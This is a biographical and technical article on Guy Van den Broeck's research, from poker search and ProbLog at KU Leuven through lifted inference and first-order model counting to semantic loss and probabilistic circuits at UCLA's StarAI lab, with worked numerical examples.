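# Guy Van den Broeck: From Lifted Inference at KU Leuven to the StarAI Lab at UCLA

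## Studies at KU Leuven and the question behind the doctorate (2004–2010)

Guy Van den Broeck is a Belgian computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he directs the Statistical and Relational Artificial Intelligence (StarAI) lab. He works on computing exact probabilities from models that combine logic with uncertainty, and he became known for lifted inference, which treats large groups of interchangeable objects together instead of one by one. His honours include the 2019 Computers and Thought Award of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, according to UCLA's faculty page *Guy Van den Broeck*.

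### Engineering and a poker program

Van den Broeck began studying engineering at KU Leuven in Belgium in 2004. According to the CV at the end of his doctoral thesis, *Lifted Inference and Learning in Statistical Relational Models* (2013), he earned a bachelor's degree in 2007, specialising in computer science and electrical engineering, and a master's degree in computer science in 2009. He graduated summa cum laude, with the congratulations of the Board of Examiners. His master's thesis, *Algorithms and assessment in no-limit computer poker*, won the Alcatel-Lucent Innovation Award.

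*Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Poker using Expected Reward Distributions* (2009), a conference paper by Van den Broeck, Driessens and Ramon, describes a program for no-limit Texas Hold'em. In the limit version of the game, the rules fix the size of each bet, and the tree of possible two-player games has about 10¹⁸ nodes, which programs of the time could search completely. In the no-limit version, players choose how much to bet. Even if a program considers only a few bet sizes, the two-player tree has an estimated 10⁷¹ nodes, and a tournament table seats up to ten players. The program therefore sampled the tree by simulating many games to the end, using most of its computing time on the moves that looked promising.

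Hidden cards add a second difficulty, because a poker player does not know how the opponent values the situation. A chess program can assume that the opponent will choose the move that hurts it most. The three researchers instead modelled the opponent's choice as a probability distribution, which they learned from a million games at an online casino and which depended on statistics about each player's recent behaviour. Their program also tracked how uncertain each estimate was.

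The program easily beat two simple rule-based players at a three-player table. In one configuration, it beat a standard version of the same search method by three small bets per game, but other settings gave unclear or slightly worse results, and the researchers drew no general conclusion. It beat a human novice over 400 games and drew with an experienced player. These results are encouraging but are weak evidence of its strength against people in general.

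### ProbLog and the move to Luc De Raedt's group

In September 2009 Van den Broeck started a doctorate at KU Leuven under Luc De Raedt, with a four-year fellowship from the Research Foundation Flanders (FWO). He joined the Declarative Languages and Artificial Intelligence (DTAI) group. His project was registered on researchportal.be as *Learning and decision theory in relational dynamic domains*. This topic, choosing actions in a changing and uncertain world, is closer to the poker work than to lifted inference, which was not yet the plan.

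Van den Broeck recalls in his acknowledgements that De Raedt left his students room to develop their own ideas and stepped in when they needed a direction. De Raedt also kept raising his expectations, and in the second year he challenged Van den Broeck to write a paper alone. Van den Broeck found this frightening but was later glad he had done it.

Much of the group's work combined logic programming with probability and machine learning. Its best-known product is ProbLog, which De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen introduced in *ProbLog* (2007) and tested on finding links in biological networks. In the programming language Prolog, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer derives what follows from them. ProbLog extends Prolog by letting the programmer attach probabilities to facts.

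*ProbLog*, an overview that Van den Broeck co-wrote (Kimmig, Gutmann and colleagues, 2011), uses a social network of five people as an example. Any two of them live in the same town with probability 0.3. If they do, they are friends, family or colleagues with a combined probability of 0.5, so a direct link has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Two rules define a path as either a direct link or a link followed by another path, and one person knows another if a path connects them. A user can then ask for the probability that Ed knows Ann. Adding up the probabilities of the separate paths would give the wrong answer, because several paths may exist at once and may share links, so some cases would be counted twice.

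Van den Broeck's first doctoral paper, *DTProbLog*, extended this language to decisions. It let the programmer mark some facts as choices and attach rewards and penalties to outcomes. Van den Broeck, Thon and colleagues also built solvers that find the choices with the highest expected reward. They presented the paper in July 2010 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

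*Viral Marketing*, a worked example on the KU Leuven group's website, has four people in a chain of trust: Bernd, Ingo, Theo and Angelika. Advertising to one person costs 2 and leads to a purchase with probability 0.2. A purchase earns 8 and persuades each neighbour in the chain to buy with probability 0.3. Advertising to someone without neighbours would lose money, since the expected return is only 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The best plan is to advertise to Ingo and Theo, in the middle of the chain, because their purchases can spread both ways. This brings an expected 0.6448 purchases, worth 5.1584, for an expected profit of 1.1584 after spending 4 on advertising.

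### First-order models and the cost of grounding

First-order models are attractive because their statements are about all objects of a kind, so the rules of the marketing example would stay the same for four million people. "Every human is mortal" is a first-order statement that covers any number of people without naming one. A propositional model has a separate variable for each fact. It can express that if it rains and the sun shines, there is a rainbow, with one variable each for rain, sun and rainbow.

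A statistical relational model combines first-order logic with probabilities to describe many related objects. ProbLog programs and Markov logic networks are two kinds. In a Markov logic network, each formula has a weight, and a situation that violates the formula becomes less likely but not impossible. Van den Broeck uses a standard example with two formulas throughout his thesis: friends of smokers tend to smoke, and smokers are more likely to get cancer.

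Writing such a model is much easier than inference, which means computing the answer to a question from a given model. The usual approach was grounding, which replaces each first-order statement with one copy for each object or combination of objects, then runs an algorithm for propositional models on the result. For a world of two people, Alice and Bob, the two formulas become six copies over eight variables, which record who smokes, who has cancer and who is whose friend. Exact inference is easy at this size. With a hundred people there are more than 10,000 variables, and exact inference on the grounded model is already out of reach. With seven billion people there are more than 10¹⁹, and just storing the model would take millions of terabytes.

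### Counting, and compiling before counting

Weighted model counting was among the strongest methods for grounded models. It means adding up the weights of all truth assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Take the formula "A or B", where A is true with probability 0.3 and B, independently, with probability 0.6. Three of the four possible assignments satisfy it:

| A | B | Weight |
|---|---|---|
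| true | true | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| true | false | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| false | true | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

The weights add up to 0.72, which is the probability of "A or B". A shorter calculation gives the same number. The formula is false only if both A and B are false, so its probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72.

The weights need not be probabilities. When they aren't, dividing by the total weight of all permitted assignments turns a weighted count into a probability. For the rainbow rule, Van den Broeck picks arbitrary weights under which the seven permitted assignments add up to 525.4. The ones that include a rainbow add up to 5.4, so the probability of a rainbow is 5.4 / 525.4, or about 1%. Many questions about probabilistic models reduce to such a division, including questions with evidence, where both counts include only the assignments that agree with what somebody has observed.

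Each additional variable doubles the number of assignments, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. Knowledge compilation avoids this by translating a formula once into a circuit, which makes later questions quick to answer. Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at UCLA, had done much of the work that Van den Broeck would build on.

The small formula "A or B" means the same as "A, or else not A and B". These two alternatives can never both be true, so their weights can be added. Within the second alternative, "not A" and "B" have no variable in common, so their weights can be multiplied. The formula becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, which again gives 0.72. (The first alternative can leave out B because B's two weights, 0.6 and 0.4, sum to one.) If the probability of A changes, the circuit stays the same and only its inputs change.

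Compilation can be very slow, and the circuit may grow exponentially if the formula's variables are densely interconnected. But a formula needs to be compiled only once, and each count afterwards takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. The Leuven group already relied on this idea, since De Raedt and colleagues had used binary decision diagrams, one family of such circuits, to compute ProbLog's probabilities. Those circuits, too, represented grounded formulas.

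### One person in a billion

A problem that needs no sophisticated algorithm shows most clearly how wasteful grounding can be. Suppose that each of the world's seven billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance of having a genetic defect, independently of everyone else. Van den Broeck asks how likely it is that at least one person has the defect, and that more than five people do.

A given person is healthy with probability 1 − 10⁻⁹. All seven billion are healthy with that probability raised to the power of seven billion, which is less than 0.001. At least one case is therefore more than 99.9% likely. For the second question, the probability of exactly *n* cases among *N* people is

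C(*N*, *n*) × (10⁻⁹)ⁿ × (1 − 10⁻⁹)ᴺ⁻ⁿ

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* people out of *N*. Exactly five cases have a probability of about 13%. Adding the results for zero to five cases gives about 30%, which leaves about 70% for more than five.

The calculation is short because it does not matter who is ill. There are about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ ways to choose five people out of seven billion, all equally likely, and the formula counts them in a single step. A grounded model has one variable per person, and a general-purpose algorithm does not take into account that these variables are interchangeable. For the first question, it would at best multiply the same number by itself seven billion times. For the second, it might go through the possible groups of five one by one. A better encoding could avoid this by keeping a running count of cases, but the algorithm would still have to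 process every person's variable.

The shortcut also works with some added detail. For example, if the defect is half as common in women as in men, people fall into two groups, and the members of each group are alike. With 3.6 billion women and 3.4 billion men, the probability of at most five cases is a sum of 21 terms, one for each possible combination of female and male cases.

Still, this problem is easy in one important respect, because one person's defect has no bearing on another's. In the model of smokers and their friends, people influence each other. They remain interchangeable as long as nobody knows anything specific about any of them, but the textbook formula no longer applies. No general algorithm could yet find the groups in a model by itself and work out how to count them.

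Logic had had something similar since 1965, when John Alan Robinson published resolution, a method of automated proof that can derive "all Greeks are mortal" from "all Greeks are human" and "all humans are mortal" in one step, no matter how many Greeks there are. The grounded version needs a separate step for each Greek. Moving a method from the grounded level to the first-order level is called lifting. David Poole had applied lifting to probabilistic inference in 2003 and others had followed, but Van den Broeck judged that their algorithms still had limited capabilities.

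Nobody had yet combined this idea with Darwiche's circuits in the way Van den Broeck's doctorate later would. De Raedt suggested the combination in August 2010, the month after the DTProbLog paper appeared. Van den Broeck was explaining knowledge compilation to him and, by Van den Broeck's account, the meeting ended when De Raedt asked, "Can you lift this?"

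## Lifted inference: the doctorate and postdoctoral years (2011–2015)

Van den Broeck had an answer to De Raedt's question within a year. In *Lifted Probabilistic Inference by First-Order Knowledge Compilation*, Van den Broeck, Taghipour and colleagues (2011) translated a first-order model into a circuit without grounding it first. Their circuits add and multiply, as Darwiche's do, but also have nodes that each stand for a group of identical calculations.

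### Counting smokers and their friends

The rule "if X smokes and X and Y are friends, then Y smokes" shows how the method works. For now, the rule has no exceptions. Friendship need not be mutual, and people may be their own friends, so a population of *n* people has *n* smoking facts and *n*² friendship facts.

An easier rule is "anyone under stress smokes". As with the genetic defect, people do not affect each other. The rule permits three of each person's four combinations of stress and smoking, so a lifted program only has to calculate 3 to the power *n*.

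That shortcut gives the wrong count for the smokers' rule, because whether Bob smokes matters to everybody who counts him as a friend. The compiler handles this in three steps:

1. It splits the problem by who smokes. Everyone in some group G smokes, and nobody outside G does. Each situation has exactly one such group, so adding up the counts for different groups counts nothing twice.
2. It simplifies the rule for a given G. The rule holds automatically if X does not smoke or if Y does. What remains is that nobody in G has a friend outside G.
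3. It compiles one pair of people of each kind. For a given G, one friendship no longer affects another, and all pairs of the same kind give the same result.

If *k* people smoke, the rule excludes *k*(*n* − *k*) friendships, one for each pairing of a smoker with a non-smoker. Each of the other friendships may exist or not, which gives 2^(*n*² − *k*(*n* − *k*)) situations. Every group of *k* smokers leads to this same number, and there are C(*n*, *k*) such groups, so one branch of the circuit covers them all. The total is the sum, for *k* from 0 to *n*, of

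C(*n*, *k*) × 2^(*n*² − *k*(*n* − *k*))

With two people, the sum has three terms:

| Smokers | Possible groups | Excluded friendships | Permitted situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 2⁴ = 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 2³ = 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 2⁴ = 16 |

The total is 48, and grounding gives the same answer. Two smoking facts and four friendship facts have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The rule forbids those in which one person smokes, the other does not, and the smoker counts the other as a friend. Either person can be the smoker, and the other three friendship facts can vary freely, so the rule forbids 2 × 2³ = 16 combinations and leaves 48. If all permitted combinations are equally likely, the probability that exactly one of the two people smokes is 16/48, or a third, compared with a half without the rule.

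With 1,000 people, the sum has 1,001 terms, whereas grounding creates 1,001,000 variables. *Skolemization for Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (Van den Broeck, Meert and Darwiche, 2013) explains how lifted programs can construct the sum automatically and evaluate it in time polynomial in the number of people. The programs available at the time for grounded formulas needed exponential time on this problem.

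A Markov logic network would give the rule a weight *w* and allow exceptions. The compiler then adds a variable for each pair of people that is true exactly when the rule holds for them, with weight e^*w* if it is true and 1 if it is false. A smoker and a non-smoker contribute a factor of 1 + e^*w*, because a friendship breaks the rule and its absence does not. Every other pair contributes 2e^*w*, since the rule holds either way. The sum becomes

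C(*n*, *k*) × (1 + e^*w*)^(*k*(*n* − *k*)) × (2e^*w*)^(*n*² − *k*(*n* − *k*))

added up over *k* as before. As with Darwiche's circuits, a new weight needs no new circuit, and here neither does a new population size.

Vibhav Gogate and Pedro Domingos independently published a similar reduction to counting in 2011. Their method searches through cases and doesn't build a circuit, so each run applies to a single population, as Van den Broeck points out.

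### What counts as lifted

Researchers had used "lifted" loosely, for almost any method that handled groups of objects together. In *On the Completeness of First-Order Knowledge Compilation for Lifted Probabilistic Inference* (2011), Van den Broeck proposed calling an inference method domain-lifted for a given model and question if its running time is polynomial in the number of objects. The smokers' sum meets this criterion, but a method whose running time doubles with each additional person does not.

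The test deliberately allows running time to grow exponentially with the number of relations in the model, on the reasoning that models are usually short and populations large. Van den Broeck acknowledged in his thesis that the definition is too strict because it excludes methods that save a lot of work without reaching polynomial time. He also acknowledged that it is too lenient because it admits some ordinary grounded methods on models with very simple connections, even where a lifted method would be exponentially faster.

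It makes general proofs possible. Before 2011, researchers mostly showed that a method could lift particular examples, and nobody knew in advance whether it would work on a new model. The first compilation rules had no clear guarantee either. They could not lift a statement as common as "if X is a friend of Y, then Y is a friend of X", because X and Y change places in it and the compiler could not divide it into separate parts for each person.

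Van den Broeck added a rule called domain recursion, which takes one person, say Alice, out of the population. Alice may or may not be her own friend, which gives two possibilities. She has a friendship in both directions or in neither with each of the other *n* − 1 people, which gives two possibilities for each of them. Removing Alice therefore contributes a factor of 2ⁿ and leaves the original problem with one person fewer. Repeating the step until nobody is left gives 2^(*n*(*n* + 1)/2) situations in total.

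With this rule, he proved that first-order knowledge compilation is domain-lifted for every model whose formulas each have at most two logical variables (placeholders such as X and Y). The theorem assumed that all statements are about everyone, with no "there is someone who". In the proof, the older rules first eliminate all facts about single objects, as they do with smoking. Every remaining fact involves both variables, so the compiler can take out one object at a time. This leaves statements with at most one variable, which the older rules can always handle.

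Computer scientists call such a result completeness, and this was the first for a substantial class of statistical relational models. The paper is the only full one in his thesis's list of publications that Van den Broeck wrote alone, so it is probably the one De Raedt had challenged him to write. According to the thesis, the class included all the models used in the lifted inference literature at the time. It excludes "a friend of a friend is a friend", which needs three variables. The two-variable limit guarantees that a model can be lifted, but some models with more variables can be lifted too.

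Chapter 5 of the thesis reports a run-time test of the new rule. Van den Broeck gave the smokers' rule a weight of 2, required friendships to be mutual, and asked for the probability that Alice smokes in populations of up to 80 people. He compared three programs:

- A compiler for grounded formulas from Darwiche's lab, c2d, became impractical above 20 people.
- The lifted program without domain recursion scaled better, although it eventually had to ground part of the model.
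- With domain recursion, the lifted program's run time was almost constant over the whole range.

The comparison slightly favours the third program, because its times exclude compilation and the others' times include it. But compilation took only two seconds at every population size, so the difference hardly matters for larger populations.

### Los Angeles, evidence and the defence

From February to June 2012, Van den Broeck was a visiting student in Darwiche's Automated Reasoning lab at UCLA. With Darwiche and lab member Arthur Choi, he lifted an approximate method for models too hard to solve exactly. The method drops links between parts of the model until exact lifted inference becomes possible, adjusts some weights to compensate, and then restores links as time allows. In experiments, restoring a few links improved on lifted belief propagation, an established approximation, by several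 orders of magnitude.

In the same year, he and Jesse Davis, a professor at KU Leuven, studied how knowing facts about particular people affects lifted inference. Such evidence is a problem because it makes people less interchangeable.

Facts about single objects are manageable. If a model has three properties, and each may be true, false or unknown for each person, people fall into at most 3³ = 27 groups, however many people there are. Van den Broeck and Davis changed the compilation so that the user can fill in the groups of known smokers and known non-smokers later, which lets one circuit work for many sets of facts. In tests with facts about half of the objects' properties, reusing a circuit was already 10 to 100 times faster at 20 objects than compiling a new one for each set of facts.

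Facts about pairs, such as who is friends with whom, are much harder to handle. Van den Broeck showed this with a small model in which objects stand for yes-or-no variables and facts about pairs switch on constraints such as "A or B". A user can express any list of these two-part constraints as evidence, and the answer to a single probability question then gives the number of assignments that satisfy the whole list. Leslie Valiant had proved in 1979 that this counting problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. So no exact method can always answer such questions in time polynomial in the amount of evidence, unless P = NP.

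This is consistent with the completeness theorem, because a domain-lifted method may take time exponential in the amount of evidence. But it limits the theorem's practical value, since many real data sets consist largely of facts about pairs. In grounded models of this type, evidence makes the problem simpler, because each known fact removes a variable.

Van den Broeck and Darwiche identified an exception at the NIPS conference in 2013. If the evidence lists who teaches whom at a school, and every teacher teaches every pupil, then two properties of individual people, being a teacher and being a pupil, can replace the whole list. Lifted inference remains feasible if a small, fixed number of such combinations can describe the facts about pairs. The number required is called the Boolean rank. When it is too high, a simpler table of facts can approximate the evidence.

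Van den Broeck defended his thesis in January 2013. The external jury members were Darwiche and the University of California, Berkeley's Stuart Russell. The thesis won the Artificial Intelligence Dissertation Award of ECCAI, the European association of national AI societies, and IBM Belgium's scientific prize for informatics.

### "There is someone who"

Van den Broeck did his postdoctoral work at UCLA and KU Leuven. His papers give his affiliation as UCLA in December 2013 and in 2014, and as KU Leuven in December 2014. One of his first projects removed the theorem's restriction to statements about everyone. Many useful statements also require someone to exist, such as "everyone has at least one friend". Lifted programs had to ground these statements and so lost most of their advantage.

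Logicians normally remove "there is someone" by Skolemization, which replaces the unnamed person with a function. "Everyone has a friend" becomes "everyone is friends with the person the function picks for them". The new statement can be true exactly when the old one can, which is enough for proving theorems. But Skolemization can change the number of solutions, and the functions it adds make the number of possible facts infinite.

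Van den Broeck and colleagues found a version that preserves the count by using negative weights. For "everyone has at least one friend", it gives each person X a new variable S and requires, for every Y, that S is true or X is not friends with Y. There are two cases for each person:

- If S is true, all 2ⁿ combinations of friendships are possible, each with weight 1.
- If S is false, X has no friends. This is a single combination, and its weight is −1.

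The weights add up to 2ⁿ − 1, the number of ways a person can have at least one friend. For all *n* people, the count is (2ⁿ − 1)ⁿ. The negative weight only subtracts the one case that the original statement forbids, although it would make no sense as a probability. Exact counting programs could already handle negative numbers.

The three researchers presented the method in 2014 at KR, a conference on knowledge representation. It extended the completeness theorem to two-variable models with any combination of "everyone" and "someone". It also made lifted inference useful for many ProbLog programs, whose rules often refer to an unnamed third party.

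If the first card in a shuffled deck is the queen of hearts, the probability that the last one is a spade is 13/51, which most people can work out in their heads. In the lecture slides *First-Order Knowledge Compilation for Probabilistic Reasoning*, Van den Broeck (2015) showed that this problem is hard for grounded circuits. A circuit that represented the deck compactly and allowed users to rule out cards in particular positions could also be used to solve a #P-complete counting problem efficiently, so no such circuit can exist unless P = NP. The first-order description takes three lines: every position has a card, every card has a position, and no position has two cards. Lifted inference uses this description to compute the number of possible orders, *n*!, in polynomial time. The third line needs three variables, so the example also shows that lifting can succeed outside the two-variable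 class.

### Databases and the three-variable boundary

Van den Broeck also began working with Dan Suciu, a database researcher at the University of Washington, and Suciu's colleague Eric Gribkoff. Database researchers faced their own version of the inference problem. A probabilistic database stores a probability with each entry, often because a program extracted the entry from text and may have made a mistake. Google's Knowledge Vault held 1.6 billion such entries. Gribkoff, Suciu and Van den Broeck (2014) wrote *Lifted Probabilistic Inference* as a guide for database researchers.

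The two fields had developed similar ideas under different names. What database researchers called "extensional" and "intensional" query evaluation correspond to lifted and grounded inference, according to *Lifted Probabilistic Inference in Relational Models*, a 2016 conference tutorial. Query evaluation and inference are both forms of weighted model counting over first-order statements, so a proof about the difficulty of one can carry over to the other.

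They differ in how much symmetry they have. In the smokers' model, all friendships have the same weight, while in a database every entry may have its own probability. This difference can determine whether a query is tractable. One example is the query "some author in the database has written some prize-winning book", where the lists of authors, prize-winning books and who wrote what are all uncertain. The query is #P-hard if each entry has a different probability, but counting is easy if the weights within each list are equal. For *k* authors and *m* winning books, the query is then false only if all *km* possible links between them are absent.

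In 2012, Manfred Jaeger and Van den Broeck showed that some first-order models cannot be domain-lifted, under an assumption from complexity theory. Beame, Gribkoff, Van den Broeck and Suciu then asked when the symmetric case stays easy in *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2014), which appeared at the database conference PODS in 2015. They found a hard statement with only three variables. Its solutions describe the possible runs of an abstract computer, so counting them solves a counting problem that researchers believe has no polynomial-time algorithm.

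Models with two variables are therefore always tractable, but some with three are not. The deck of cards is a three-variable model that is tractable, and Beame and colleagues proved that a large family of database queries is tractable with any number of variables. At the time of the thesis, Van den Broeck listed "a friend of a friend is a friend" among the open cases; he knew exactly which symmetries it had, but not how to exploit them.

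Other researchers have since extended the tractable classes. *Weighted model counting beyond two-variable logic* (2018) used a modified form of the Skolemization method. Later work added counting quantifiers, as in "everyone has exactly two friends", and *Weighted First Order Model Counting with Directed Acyclic Graph Axioms* (2023) dealt with relations that never lead back to their starting point. By 2025 there was also a polynomial-time method for facts about pairs when the network these facts form has bounded treewidth, which roughly means that it is close to a tree.

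In 2015, Van den Broeck also wrote a paper with Vaishak Belle and Andrea Passerini on approximate inference in models that mix discrete and continuous variables. It won the best paper award at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI).

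## The StarAI lab, probabilistic circuits and the 2019 award (2015–2021)

Van den Broeck's UCLA professorship began in September 2015, according to the business directory The Org, the month after his postdoctoral post at KU Leuven ended. He started as an assistant professor and built up a research group, the StarAI lab. Its website gives no founding date, but the lab was hosting visiting students under that name by 2018. The name was already familiar in the field from the StarAI workshops, where he had presented papers since 2012.

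The StarAI Lab lists machine learning, knowledge representation and reasoning as its main subjects. *UCLA Computer Scientist Named Sloan Fellow*, a 2020 news item from UCLA's Samueli engineering school, describes a more specific aim of unifying machine learning from data with the older, logic-based branch of AI. Lifted inference mostly starts from a model written by a person. In much of the new lab's work, a program learned the model from data, and the researchers looked for ways to keep logic and exact probabilities in it.

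Van den Broeck also continued older lines of work. His paper with Ismail Ilkan Ceylan and Darwiche on probabilistic databases that allow for unrecorded facts won the best student paper award at KR in 2016, according to his UCLA publication list.

### Semantic loss

A neural network that sorts images into classes normally learns from labelled examples. It outputs one number per class, and training adjusts the network until the number for the right class is close to 1. An unlabelled image contributes nothing to this process, even though it is certain to belong to exactly one class. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) turned that knowledge into a training signal in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*. Jingyi Xu was a master's student in the lab and Zilu Zhang an intern, according to the StarAI Lab's list of members. They and their co-authors presented the work at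 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2018.

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. To compute the semantic loss, one treats each output as the probability that a yes-or-no statement is true, independently of the others. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the statements, taken together, satisfy a given logical constraint. Suppose that there are three classes, the outputs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the constraint is "exactly one is true":

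| True statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the first | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 |
| Only the second | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054 |
| Only the third | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024 |

The probabilities add up to 0.582, and the negative natural logarithm of 0.582 is about 0.54. With outputs of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the loss would fall to about 0.04, and with a third for each class it would rise to about 0.81. Training on unlabelled images therefore pushes the outputs towards a single class. It does not favour the right class over a wrong one, since 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 have the same loss as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The network has to learn which class is right from the few labelled images, and the researchers add the ordinary loss on those images to the semantic loss.

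The sum of 0.582 is a weighted model count, as in Van den Broeck's doctoral work. A program can evaluate the formula for "exactly one" directly. For more complicated constraints, Xu and colleagues compiled the formula into one of Darwiche's circuits. A pass up the circuit gives the loss, and a pass back down shows how to adjust each output.

Several earlier methods replaced "and" and "or" with approximate arithmetic, so two ways of writing the same constraint could lead to different losses. Semantic loss depends only on which combinations the constraint permits. Xu and colleagues also listed properties that such a loss should have. For instance, a stricter constraint should never lower it, and a constraint that fixes a single output should work like an ordinary label. They proved that semantic loss is the only function with all these properties, up to a constant factor.

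They then tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FASHION) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), after removing most of the labels. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly. Ladder nets were a leading method for learning from few labels at the time.

| Images | Labels used | Base network | With semantic loss | Ladder nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
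| MNIST | 100 | 78.46 | 98.38 | 98.94 |
| FASHION | 100 | 69.45 | 86.74 | 81.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 77.13 | 81.79 | 79.60 |

These were large gains for one extra term in the loss. On MNIST, however, an older technique that rewards confident predictions reached 96.27%, so most of the improvement did not depend on logic. The CIFAR-10 result came from a single run, and by the time the ICML version appeared, another group had already beaten it by five percentage points. When all the labels were available, semantic loss made almost no difference.

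The case for using logic is stronger when the outputs have to fit together. A ranking of four kinds of sushi takes 16 yes-or-no outputs, one for each kind in each position, and only 24 of the 65,536 combinations are valid rankings. Xu and colleagues trained a simple network to predict such a ranking from a person's ranking of six other kinds. It produced a valid ranking in 2.72% of test cases and the correct one in 1.01%. Semantic loss raised these figures to 55.28% and 13.59%. In a second test, on shortest paths across a small grid, the share of valid paths rose from 6.99% to 69.89%, and the share of correct ones from 5.62% to 28.51%. Individual outputs became slightly less accurate in both tests. Many answers remained invalid because a loss penalizes forbidden combinations without ruling them out.

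### From decision diagrams to probabilistic circuits

*Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams*, a 2014 paper by Kisa, Van den Broeck and colleagues, had already introduced a method for ruling out impossible combinations. Van den Broeck was then a postdoc with Darwiche's group at UCLA. The method starts with a circuit for a logical constraint, in which each sum represents a decision between alternatives, and attaches a probability to every alternative. The resulting distribution covers only the combinations that the constraint permits. If the constraint describes rankings, an answer that puts two kinds of sushi in first place has probability zero, whatever probabilities are attached to the alternatives.

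Three years later, *Learning the Structure of Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams* (Liang, Bekker and Van den Broeck, 2017) showed how to learn both the structure and the parameters of such a diagram from data. The program it introduced, LearnPSDD, achieved the best likelihoods then known on six data sets and could keep its models consistent with a logical constraint during learning. The models also compared well in size with sum-product networks, another kind of circuit.

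By then there were many kinds of circuits that computed exact probabilities with sums and products, including arithmetic circuits, sum-product networks and cutset networks, but each had its own notation and literature. Antonio Vergari, a postdoc in the lab, and YooJung Choi, a doctoral student, worked with Van den Broeck on a common framework, which they called probabilistic circuits. Vergari, Choi and colleagues (2020) taught it in a tutorial, *Probabilistic Circuits*, at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence that August. In October, Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck (2020) released an unfinished manuscript, also titled *Probabilistic Circuits*, that described the framework at length.

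They were reacting to a trade-off in machine learning. Neural models that generate images, such as variational autoencoders, fit complicated data well but can only approximate answers to basic probability questions. Simpler models from the 1960s, such as hidden Markov models, gave exact answers quickly but could describe much less. A probabilistic circuit can have millions of connections, like a neural network, and still give exact answers if its structure meets certain conditions.

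### A small circuit and three conditions

A probabilistic circuit has three kinds of parts. Inputs are simple distributions, often over a single variable. Products combine distributions as if they were independent, and weighted sums mix them. For example, a circuit for rain and traffic jams in a city could mix winter days and summer days:

| Season | Weight | Probability of rain | Probability of a jam |
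|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Summer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The circuit multiplies along each row and adds the results. The probability of rain and a jam on the same day is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.204. Rain and jams are independent within a season but not over the whole year, because both are more common in winter.

The probability of a jam whatever the weather is called a marginal. One could calculate it by adding the probabilities of a jam with rain (0.204) and a jam without rain (0.396), which gives 0.6. The circuit offers a shortcut. Since rain and no rain have a total probability of 1, one replaces both rain inputs with 1 and evaluates the circuit once:

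0.4 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.6

With 100 unobserved yes-or-no variables, the first method would have to add up 2¹⁰⁰ cases, while the second would still need one pass. Dividing 0.204 by 0.6 gives the conditional probability of rain given a jam, which is 34%.

Choi and colleagues spell out when such shortcuts are valid:

- **Decomposability:** the inputs of a product have no variables in common. If a product contained two inputs about rain, replacing each with 1 would ignore the fact that both depend on the same weather.
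- **Smoothness:** all inputs of a sum cover the same variables. If the summer branch left out jams, a full list of cases would include that branch twice, once with a jam and once without, but the shortcut would count it once.
- **Determinism:** for any complete description of a situation, at most one input of a sum is non-zero.

Smoothness and decomposability together make marginals and conditional probabilities tractable. Determinism is needed to find the most likely combination of values. The quick method for this replaces every sum with a maximum, which gives the wrong answer in the traffic example. The largest value in either branch is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.324, for a dry summer day without a jam, so the method returns "dry, no jam". Over the whole year, that combination has a probability of 0.344, but "dry, jam" has 0.396 because winter and summer both contribute substantially to it.

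The circuit fails here because the same weather and traffic can occur in either season, so both branches are non-zero. If the season were a third variable, only one branch could be non-zero at a time and the method would be correct, but the question would then be about season, weather and traffic together. Choi and colleagues proved that determinism and a weaker form of decomposability are sufficient for the quick method. Both conditions are also necessary for the method to work for every choice of numbers in the circuit.

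At the 2021 NeurIPS conference, Vergari, Choi, Van den Broeck and two co-authors presented a "Compositional Atlas". It breaks complicated questions into basic operations on circuits, such as products, powers and logarithms, and gives conditions under which each is tractable. Researchers can then check a long calculation one step at a time. For example, *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023), which builds on the atlas, notes that taking a logarithm is #P-hard in general but tractable for deterministic circuits.

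### Explaining predictions and assessing defendants

The lab applied the same kind of analysis to SHAP scores, a popular way of dividing a model's prediction among its features. The calculation starts from the average prediction and reveals one feature at a time. A feature's score is the change in the expected prediction when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. Suppose a model outputs 1 for loan applicants with a high income and no debts, and 0 for everyone else, and half of all applicants meet each condition, independently. The average prediction is 0.25. For a successful applicant, revealing the income raises the expected prediction by 0.25 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is 0.375. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), including Suciu, proved that for independent features, computing the scores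 is exactly as hard as computing the model's average prediction. That is tractable for linear regression and decision trees but #P-hard for logistic regression and common neural networks. If the features depend on each other, computing the scores can be #P-hard even for trivial classifiers. The same is true if the probabilities come directly from a data set, so under standard assumptions, a published algorithm for decision trees could not be repaired to give exact scores in polynomial time. These results do not rule out approximations. The paper won a distinguished paper award at AAAI in 2021.

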